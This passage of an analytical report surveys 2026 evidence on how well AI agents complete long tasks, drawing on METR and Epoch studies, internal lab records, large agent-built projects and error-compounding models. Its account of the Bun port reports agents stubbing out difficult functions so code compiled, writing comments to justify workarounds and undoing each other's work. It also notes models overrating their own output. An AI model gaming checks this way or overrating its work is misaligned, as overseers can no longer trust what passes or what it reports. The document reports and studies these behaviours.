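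In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison and 3.6 points above Opus 5.5's October score. Each task is a single issue in an existing project, yet even the best model missed about half the available credit.

### Epoch AI grades its own kind of work

Hong's study for Epoch AI, published on November 17, 2026, covered more than code. The work was graded by hand, and none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task.

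Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. An employer choosing between them on benchmarks alone would have missed this gap. Claude Fable 5.2 did most of the work, but none of its tasks met the standard, so nothing was ready to use. How much time such work saves depends on what is missing.

In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. These faults are more serious than bad formatting. If a report has the right numbers but gives most of its space to a minor one, someone who understands the results has to rewrite it. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check its own report may not reveal that it needs rewriting.

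The models did best at analyzing a data center, a task on which two Claude models reached the level of a contractor. This fits the distinction between a worker with little context and someone who knows the organization. These judgments reflect the tastes of one research group, Epoch, and another employer might accept work that Epoch would reject.

### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

METR has also begun to test work that depends on judgment. In June, METR (2026) concluded that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to verify, but that they were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgment. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included two tasks that required such judgment.

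In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR develops such evaluations itself, so its researchers might use the designs they scored. An evaluation that runs and produces a number is easy to write, but it is hard to choose something worth measuring and to make sure that a high score reflects it.

Accounts of the result differ. Newsroom America, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although their ratings had risen within a year to borderline above their bar. The accounts could both be accurate if a design can be good enough to take seriously but not one METR would want to run. In that case, the models have improved quickly but still produced nothing METR could use. The ratings are better evidence of how fast the models are improving, but someone who wants to hand over the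 work today has more reason to care whether the designs are useful.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a similar task in September to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. That task, one of five, came from a dataset of conceptual arguments that already had ratings. A program can compare a model's answers with such ratings, so a task can require judgment and still allow automatic scoring. The ratings are the weak point, because thoughtful people disagree about philosophical arguments and a model that departs from the ratings is not always wrong.

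Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by the models' trouble with open-ended tasks. He welcomed the more creative evaluations but thought much more work was needed to understand the results. That seems right, since two tasks test very little of the judgment that research requires.

### Strict graders, missing instructions and second chances

Strict or inconsistent graders explain part of these failures. In METR's March study, adjusting for noise reduced the gap between test scores and maintainers' verdicts from 34.9 percentage points to 24.2. By this measure, maintainers' rejection of good human code accounts for about three tenths of the gap. METR also tried a more lenient standard, accepting a change if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, but the models'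 scores under it were still only about half their test scores.

FrontierCode may be stricter than the projects it draws on. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because Cognition's checks found rare cases that the original developers missed. In one instance, an AI agent found a security flaw in the merged human code. Some real contributors would therefore lose points too, so 100% is not the right standard for a skilled person working at normal speed.

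Missing instructions matter more in some studies than in others. For the August 2025 study, METR's staff read all 18 issues and judged that an agent could solve them without private knowledge, because both projects hold their discussions in public. In the March study, METR did not ask the agents for tests, but it told the maintainers not to mark them down for leaving tests out. More generally, OpenAI notes that issues in public projects were written as part of a conversation, often a long one, so an agent that sees only the opening message may lack something the developers settled later.

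FrontierCode, by contrast, deliberately leaves gaps in its instructions. A user could probably raise an agent's score by listing every convention and every place to look for the bug. But someone would have to know all this and write it down, which can be a large part of the work on a project of several days. A low score on these tasks is therefore a fair measure of how much help the agent still needs, even if it could write the code well with full instructions.

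The lack of a chance to revise probably matters most. In both METR studies, the agents had one attempt and got no feedback. The human changes in the control group were the final merged versions, and most developers revise their code after review before it is merged. METR therefore doesn't treat its results as a limit on what the models can do, and it expects better prompts to fix many of the problems with code quality and conventions.

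Letting an agent revise its work after comments could help considerably. Suppose a submission has four faults, and each round of comments removes each remaining fault with a probability of 80%. The chance that no faults remain is 0.8⁴, or 41%, after one round and 0.96⁴, or 85%, after two. This assumes the reviewer spots every fault and the agent adds no new ones, so real submissions would need more rounds.

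Each round also takes reviewers' time, which is already scarce. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer had doubled. An agent could review its own work instead, but a model that rates its own output above better human work is a poor substitute for an outside reviewer.

Revision should help most with the faults METR found in 2025. A comment such as "add documentation" takes seconds to write, and the agent can act on it immediately. The faults in Epoch's research tasks are harder to fix this way, because the reviewer would have to do part of the research to tell the agent which finding matters most.

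## What AI companies' own records show

METR and Epoch AI chose the tasks in those studies, but AI companies can also examine the jobs their own researchers give agents in their everyday work. At OpenAI in October 2026, agents working without help completed about a third of the jobs that would take a person four to eight hours. That is much less than one would expect from models with week-long time horizons, although OpenAI and METR may define an hour of human work differently.

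### The research intern

OpenAI published detailed figures on September 6, 2026, when it announced its automated research intern. It gave no success rate for tasks that take a few days, the longest tasks in its definition of the intern.

Many of the September figures measure how much researchers use agents. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. The October figures from OpenAI's next report were 5.7 agent workdays per researcher and a median of $2,400 a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

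Some evidence also suggests that the agents are useful. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead. Agents can apparently repair faults in OpenAI's private systems, which a contractor would need time to learn. But this work gives quick feedback, because it is usually obvious whether a broken experiment runs again.

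OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. For a team of ten, that implies a belief that six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, or that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is within the range of 1.4 to 2 that METR's survey found for the value of people's work. Both estimates rely on people's own judgment, and people have previously misjudged how much AI helps them.

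### Success without help

OpenAI's November report estimates how often agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them without anyone stepping in:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely with the kind of work. EconoTimes reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing serving code, which runs trained models for users. The overall rate therefore depends on which tasks researchers delegate. If half the tasks were monitoring and half serving code, the overall rate would be 52%. If monitoring rose to 70% of the tasks, the rate would rise to 63% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's mix of tasks did change between March and October, so better models may explain only part of the increase.

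OpenAI explained in September that it produces these figures by having an agent judge whether each task succeeded, then sorting the tasks by how long a human would take, which is estimated rather than timed. It leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain, which could change the success rate considerably. If 37 out of 100 tasks succeed, 43 fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 37 out of 80, or 46%. The true rate would be 37% if all the uncertain tasks had failed and 57% if they had all succeeded. Researchers may be especially likely to abandon a task without comment when the result is useless, in which case the reported rate is too high.

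However, success without help is a strict standard. Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so a rate that counts only unaided successes would exclude them. The engineer in the search-engine project would also have failed by this standard, because her manager approved the target on the first day and a colleague told her about the safety recalls. The unaided rate is the right one for someone who wants to delegate a job and leave, but someone willing to answer a question or two can expect more from the same agent.

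### Naam's factor of 33

Naam argues that records like these contradict the popular charts of AI progress. In his comparison, the 80% horizons that benchmarks suggest for OpenAI's models are 33 times as long as those implied by the company's internal data. For Google's models, they are 41 times as long.

Naam also estimates that the best model available on September 1 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his central estimate for Google. These ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. They are less informative than the ratios of 33 and 41 because they may compare one company's best model with another company's records. If Naam used the same internal estimates throughout, the matched benchmark horizons are about six and a half hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google.

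Google's data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, released in October. In the accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

The 12-minute figure for OpenAI is plausible. If we place OpenAI's two October success rates at the geometric midpoints of their bands, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draw the type of curve METR uses through them, the 50% horizon is 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon is 16 minutes. The 80% horizon is far outside the two bands, so it depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The 50% horizon is more reliable because it is close to the data. It is about one eighteenth of the working week that METR's November update reported for GPT-6 Astra, so the gap is still large at 50%.

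The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. Over seven months, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. This matches Naam's observation that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than expected from extrapolating METR's chart. This evidence suggests that agents became more likely to succeed at long jobs but not much more reliable on short ones.

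### What could explain the gap

Naam reconstructs his benchmark figures by converting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, into a METR time horizon. The conversion adds error because a model can do better or worse on METR's tasks than its ECI score suggests, but the result is not far from METR's direct measurements. A week-long 50% horizon implies an 80% horizon of between 3 hours 20 minutes and seven hours. At the lower end, Naam's ratio for OpenAI would fall from 33 to about 17, so the reconstruction could account for a factor of two but not for most of the gap.

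Researchers also choose what to delegate, which could bias the comparison either way. If they delegate only jobs that suit agents, the success rates are higher than they would be across all research work, and Naam's gap is too small. But if an agent has a 35% chance of completing a six-hour job, a researcher saves time on average by letting it try, as long as checking the attempt takes less than about two hours. She may sensibly delegate many jobs that she expects the agent to fail. As agents improve, she will probably delegate harder jobs, which would hold down the success rate and hide some of the progress.

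Some of the tasks may also be impossible. Benchmark designers normally check that someone can solve each task, but a researcher may ask for a speed-up that the hardware doesn't allow or an analysis of data that no longer exist. Even a small share of impossible tasks greatly shortens the 80% horizon. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, an agent would have to complete all the others to reach 80%.

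The next table shows OpenAI's October rates with the impossible tasks removed, and the curve refitted to those rates. This adjustment is correct only if impossible tasks are equally common in both bands, which is assumed here.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |
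| 30% | 5.7 hours | 1.3 hours |

If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, Naam's ratio would fall from 33 to about 12. But impossible tasks alone can't plausibly account for the whole gap. An agent with an 80% horizon of six and a half hours should complete at least 80% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that are possible. For its success rate across all tasks in that band to be as low as the 35% OpenAI observed, more than half of them would have to be impossible.

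The largest uncertainty may be whose working speed the companies' estimates assume. METR counts the hours a skilled person new to the project would need, while OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time a human would take. If that human is an OpenAI researcher who knows the code, the two measures differ greatly. On METR's own code, maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as the people METR had hired. At that rate, a job that takes an insider 12 minutes would take a newcomer between one hour and 3.6 hours, and Naam's ratio would shrink to between two and seven. This explanation fails if OpenAI's estimates are for a generic skilled worker. The factor of 5 to 18 also comes from a small comparison on one organization's code.

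Together, these adjustments could remove most or all of the gap, but nobody has measured any of them at OpenAI or Google. Naam's ratios are therefore poor evidence that METR's horizons are wrong by a factor of 33. They support his practical point much better, which is that a company can't use a model's benchmark horizon to judge how long a job its staff can safely delegate. In October, for example, a manager at OpenAI who expected four successes in five on six-hour jobs would have seen far fewer.

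The companies could settle much of this by having people attempt a random sample of the delegated tasks. That would show how long the tasks take, which people take that long, and how many of the tasks are impossible.

### Anthropic's faster progress

Anthropic has published less data of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. The percentages come from an index that weights tasks by human working time, and Claude itself provides some of the ratings behind it.

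In one example from Anthropic, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, fixed it, tested the fix and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. This is substantial engineering, but it can count as a success more easily than OpenAI's unaided tasks because a person can guide the work along the way.

METR also sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic supplied free AI use for the project.

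METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

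When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI's contribution alone would make it about 1.7 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. But METR's visit to Anthropic was not a controlled experiment, since no part of the company worked without AI for comparison.

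Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because, according to the report, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, and it says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has to treat the overall estimate largely as METR's expert judgment, although the benchmark trend gives it some independent support.

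The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public and private accounts had already differed in emphasis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but placed it below a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was only just under two. Anthropic thought the true figure was probably lower but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public statement was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to two.

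In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) draws on METR's assessment to say that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but the extrapolation starts from about a year of benchmark scores, mostly from tasks with clear answers.

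### Faster research without finished projects

A company can double its pace even if its agents never finish a project on their own. Suppose a research project consists of ten steps, each of which takes a person one day. If agents can do five of the steps almost instantly, the researcher finishes in about five days instead of ten. An agent working alone would still fail at the first step it couldn't do.

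Anthropic's figures fit this pattern. If Claude did 26% of the work without taking up any human time and people did the rest at their old speed, the company would work about 1.35 times as fast. Any further speedup would have to come from other sources, such as help with tasks that people still lead or more experiments running at once.

At OpenAI, people still seem to make most of the decisions about what to work on. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced there up to August. This is weak evidence by itself, because a plan is short even when it determines months of work. But interviews for the November report support the same conclusion. Researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", and they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that came up in the interviews. They also said that OpenAI's coding agent,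 Codex, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, so this division of labor may not last.

METR's measure of Anthropic's progress also reflects engineering skill only very indirectly. It tracks how quickly new models improve on benchmarks, which depends on the whole company's work. Agents that write experiment code could help engineers greatly even if they can't produce a change that a maintainer would accept.

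Google DeepMind's finding of no significant end-to-end acceleration is weak evidence that its agents are poor engineers, and a doubled pace at Anthropic is similarly weak evidence that Claude can replace an engineer. OpenAI names computing power as another limit on research. If every experiment has to wait a week for processors, even agents that match the best engineers would speed up the research very little.

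## Large projects that AI agents have completed

In 2026, OpenAI's agents failed most of their longer jobs when nobody helped them, but other agents finished projects that would probably have taken people thousands of hours. These projects are the strongest evidence that agents can complete long projects, although the best-documented ones had the unusual advantage of starting from an existing program or proof.

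### Porting Bun in 11 days

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to port all 535,496 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner created Bun, and Anthropic had bought it five months earlier. Zig programmers have to release memory by hand, and forgetting to release it, or releasing it twice, had caused many of Bun's leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

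In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says he decided that the new code should follow the old file by file, with the same structure and behavior, and that the agents should port everything at once. He and Claude spent about three hours working out how to write each common Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. Agents then worked out how long the program needs each piece of memory and recorded the answers in a table for later agents to consult. Sumner read both documents and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

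At the peak, 64 agents worked at once in four separate copies of the code. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others reviewed it for faults and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers saw only the changes and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found code that compiled without errors but would have released the same memory twice.

None of the first draft worked. It produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents divided up and fixed. They then ran Bun's own tests, which could be used unchanged on the Rust version because they are written in TypeScript. On Linux, the tests make nearly 1.4 million comparisons between actual and expected results. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port on May 14, once every test passed on all six platforms and he had checked that none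 were being skipped.

The project had several false starts. Two minutes into the full port, agents began undoing each other's work with version-control commands. Later, they got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner generally corrected the instructions rather than the code. He banned the commands and told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it. Agents stopped writing empty functions within hours. Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents and reading their output.

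The tests also missed some faults. Sumner counted 19 regressions (things that had worked before the port and then broke), all of which the team has fixed. In one, the code set a size limit to 64 as a placeholder, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value, but none did. The number of long file names Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded it. The new version also fixed 128 bugs. After 2,000 builds in a row, it used 609 megabytes of memory, compared with 6.7 gigabytes before.

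Sumner thinks that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. That is roughly 6,000 working hours, or 150 times the week-long horizon that METR estimated for GPT-6 Astra in its November update. But divided evenly among 1,448 files, it comes to about four hours per file, including debugging. On tasks of that length, even the older Opus 4.6 has a 65% chance of success according to METR's curve. The port was therefore closer to many half-day jobs than to one 6,000-hour job. The guide kept the results consistent, and the compiler and tests exposed most of the failures. Some of the work did require a view of the whole program, such as working out where to move code so that no two parts depended on each other.

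### GitHub's port in 128 pieces

Sumner ported everything at once because a gradual port needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts. GitHub instead gradually ported its Copilot runtime, the scaffold behind its coding agents, from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. The engineer Stephen Toub led the port. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that it took about 14.5 weeks and that agents wrote most of the code at a cost of roughly $120,000.

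InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team replaced the old runtime piece by piece, through 128 pull requests, while continuing to release new versions. The existing end-to-end tests, which check the behavior of the whole program, ran against the new code at every stage. If a test failed after a piece was ported, the team could look for the fault in that piece.

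According to Toub, quoted in *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026), each agent session had its own copy of the code and its own branch (a separate line of changes), and could start child sessions. Porting the part of the runtime that coordinates sessions took 15 child sessions. With separate copies, the sessions couldn't overwrite each other's files, which the agents at Bun had done.

GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović considers this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the changes and built the code that lets other programs use the runtime. But nobody read all 800,000 lines. The pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines each, far more than a reviewer can check closely at nine a week, so GitHub must have relied heavily on its tests.

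In GitHub's benchmarks, the Rust runtime was three to six times as fast as the old one when it ran as a separate process. Toub estimates that before agents, the port would have taken a whole team a year or two. During these few months, most of his colleagues were free to add features to the runtime.

### Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using dozens of Claude agents under one researcher, Tianyi Peng. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language, in this case Lean, that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians had been working on formalizing a proof of the theorem since 2024 and expected it to take years. The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the length of Lean's main library of mathematics.

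Several earlier attempts at the same project had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and colleagues had built at Columbia University. It keeps a graph of theorem statements, in which each theorem is linked to the ones its proof depends on. An agent looking for work could see from the graph what the project still needed, without having to remember what the others had done.

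The graph also lets agents work in parallel. Once an intermediate theorem has an exact statement, one agent can try to prove it while another uses it in a later proof. The second agent doesn't need to know how the first proof works, only that Lean will eventually accept it. Parts of an ordinary program are harder to separate because a function can meet its written description and still be too slow, or have side effects that other code relies on.

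Anthropic credits Prove2Me for the improvement but did not test how much of it came from the graph. The platform also sped up Lean and let agents search for theorems by plain-language descriptions. The failed attempts supplied about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof.

Peng intervened much less than Sumner. His mathematical input consisted of occasional high-level instructions, such as asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon. He could leave them alone because Lean would reject any invalid step and the agents were following a published version of the proof. A separate program confirmed that they had proved the right statement. Lean doesn't check whether a proof is short or easy to read, but this project required neither.

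### Rebuilding programs without a supervisor

In all three projects, an expert in the field steered the agents. MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, tests agents without this help. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original any number of times, read the documentation and try its own version on some of the tests. Epoch AI keeps about a third of the tests hidden, and counts a program as solved only if the new version produces exactly the same output as the original on every test.

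This demands more design work than the two ports did, because an agent on MirrorCode must design the structure of the whole program, while the agents at Bun could keep the structure of the old code. The MirrorCode agent also has fewer ways to cheat, since it has no internet access and scoring takes place on a separate system without the original program. When the researchers told agents to try to cheat, none succeeded.

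One of the 25 programs is gotree, a toolkit for analyzing evolutionary trees, with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, so gotree doesn't strictly count as solved, but the one failure involved an obscure command for editing dates and would matter little to most users.

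Even two weeks is 80 hours of work, far beyond the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6, the previous version of the model. The gotree result shows that an agent can work for many hours on a single program without a person to correct it. The longest such run that Epoch AI reports lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. But gotree is a single result on a task with an unusually exact specification, so it doesn't show that METR's 12-hour figure was wrong.

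MirrorCode tests models on a fixed list of programs, so its results also include failures. The Decoder reports that in June 2026, Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks. Clark (2026) notes that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and completed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

The programs are open source, so the models may have seen the original code in training. But agents rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed to rebuild some that they apparently had memorized. Memorization therefore can't explain all of the results, though it may have raised the scores.

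Scores are much lower on a similar test, Mercor's *ProgramBench*, where the highest in August was 4.3%. Its 100 programs range from small command-line tools to the video processor FFmpeg and the database SQLite. Many are much larger than gotree, and the agent gets only the program and its documentation, which probably explains much of the difference. Agents can rebuild some programs that would take a person weeks, but their success still depends heavily on the program's size and on how much material they have to check their work against.

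### Starting without a program to copy

Agents have also built large programs from scratch. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler cost $20,000 to produce, has 100,000 lines of code, and can compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor. The agents had no starting code, but they had a clear target, because C has a published standard and compiling and running Linux is a pass-or-fail test.

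Building a product with no fixed target is a better test of whether agents need such a target. OpenAI describes a repository that started with no human-written code and had about a million lines five months later. Three engineers directed the agents, for a total of about 15 engineer-months. The Bun port added about the same number of lines with one engineer in 11 days.

OpenAI's project began with GPT-5, a much older model than the one Sumner used, which makes the comparison partly unfair to OpenAI. Its engineers also had to decide what the product should do, while Sumner could follow the existing program. Agents could evidently write most of a large new product, but people had to stay involved for much longer than in Sumner's project.

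### The projects nobody writes about

A single success shows that something is possible, but not how often it happens. Suppose 40 companies attempt a port like Bun's and ten succeed. If only those ten publish an account, readers won't know that the other 30 failed. The people who publish may also have a commercial interest. Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells the agents he used, and GitHub sells Copilot.

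Microsoft has published both the successes and the failures of GitHub's coding agent in dotnet/runtime, a core part of its .NET programming platform. Over ten months, the agent opened 878 pull requests and the team merged 535, or 61%. Some of the others may still have been open at the time. The merged ones added about 180 lines each on average, so they were ordinary changes rather than large projects. If about two in five small changes don't get merged, large ports are unlikely to succeed nearly every time.

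The time saved by the successful projects is also hard to estimate, because no team of people did the same work for comparison. Sumner's estimate of three engineers for a year does not look inflated, as each of them would have had to port and debug about 740 lines every working day. But he also says that Bun would never have spent a year on this. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) recalls a well-known essay from 2000 that called rewriting from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company can make. Bun therefore gained a more stable program for $165,000 of AI use, plus the time of Sumner and his colleagues, but did not save a year's pay for three engineers.

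There is little evidence about how these projects were maintained after completion, and most of it concerns Bun. Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since June 17, and Willison (2026) confirmed in July that this version was running on millions of devices. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change.

*How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, by the skeptical developer Tom Lockwood (2026), reports that by July 27 Bun had gone 11 weeks without a regular release, though it had not previously missed a month since 2022. In the preceding 18 days, the number of open pull requests from the project's AI account had risen from 1,277 to 2,475. This backlog may mainly reflect agents proposing changes faster than people could review them, rather than faults in the port. Even so, a team that can port its program in 11 days may still need months to get the result ready for release.

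The Bun team maintains a lot of Rust code that it didn't write, but Sumner says anyone who understood the Zig version can understand the Rust one because the port is so literal. Engineers who take over a program that agents designed from scratch will have no older version to guide them.

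## Error compounding as an explanation

The agents that ported Bun made thousands of mistakes and still finished. Agents fail at many other long tasks, and a common explanation is that errors compound. A longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong, and one mistake can spoil everything that depends on it. With simple arithmetic, we can use this idea to predict how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Some of these predictions match the evidence, but the arithmetic leaves out an agent's ability to find and fix its own mistakes.

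### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the agent's chance of success is:

P(success) = pⁿ

At 99% accuracy per step, the agent completes 90% of 10-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. Setting pⁿ to one half and solving for n gives the number of steps at which it succeeds half the time:

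n₅₀ = ln 0.5 / ln p

If errors are independent and any error fails the task, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. That tenfold increase in length comes from an improvement that would look trivial on a test of single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can do, even when accuracy rises only from 99.8% to 99.9%.

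If each step would take a person one minute, 693 steps amount to about eleven and a half hours of work, close to Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. The error-compounding model therefore implies that Opus 4.6 makes about one fatal mistake per thousand minutes of human work.

### A half-life for agents

Counting steps is arbitrary in real engineering, where fixing a bug could be one step or fifty. Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore used human working time instead. He assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of a fatal error in the next minute of work is the same however far the agent has already come. The probability of completing a task that takes a person time t is then:

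P(success) = 2^(−t/h₅₀)

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so the 50% horizon h₅₀ is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

An agent's half-life, which is its 50% horizon, also determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the half-life, and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes, but METR measured 15. Ord found that his curve, which has one adjustable number per agent instead of two, fit METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of early 2025 were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

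For Opus 4.6 the prediction is much worse. A half-life of 12 hours implies an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, but the published figure is a little over an hour. Other curve fits would close much of this gap. When METR uses the same steepness for every model and corrects for noisy human times, it gets a 50% horizon of 7 hours 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 30 minutes. The half-life model would then predict an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours, which is too high by a factor of 1.7 instead of more than three.

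The model also underestimates success on long tasks. Under the model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate. OpenAI's records of delegated research work allow a rough check, because tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band are twice as long as those in the two-to-four-hour band. In October 2026, agents completed 46% of the shorter tasks, so the model predicts 21% for the longer ones, but they completed 35%. In March, the shorter tasks' rate was 23%, which gives a prediction of 5% for the longer ones, and agents completed 13%.

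People deviate even further from a constant hazard rate. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would then imply a success rate of 0.4% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20% of tasks of that length. (Ord's paper gives the implied rate as 6.25%, which is the value at six hours.) Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, but also that the pattern may arise because the data combine people of different ability.

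### Easy and hard tasks together

Differences in difficulty between tasks can produce the same pattern for agents. METR's results for GPT-5 showed that an agent may always solve some tasks near its 50% horizon and never solve others, so tasks of equal length don't all have the same risk of failure.

Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 60 hours on half of all tasks and only four hours on the other half. Its hazard rate is constant on every task. Its average success rate at 12 hours is 50%, the same as for an agent with a single half-life of 12 hours, but at other lengths the two agents differ:

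| Time the task takes a person | One half-life of 12 hours | Half-lives of 60 and 4 hours | METR's curve for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 98% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 91% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 73% | 65% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 39% | 40% |
| 40 hours | 10% | 32% | 34% |

The mixture nearly matches METR's curve for tasks of 12 hours or more. On shorter tasks it closes only part of the gap, and matching the curve would require adding some tasks that the agent fails almost at once. Average success falls slowly at long task lengths because the agent has already failed nearly all the hard tasks, so almost all the remaining successes are on easy ones. The agent's risk of failure per hour therefore appears to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant on each task.

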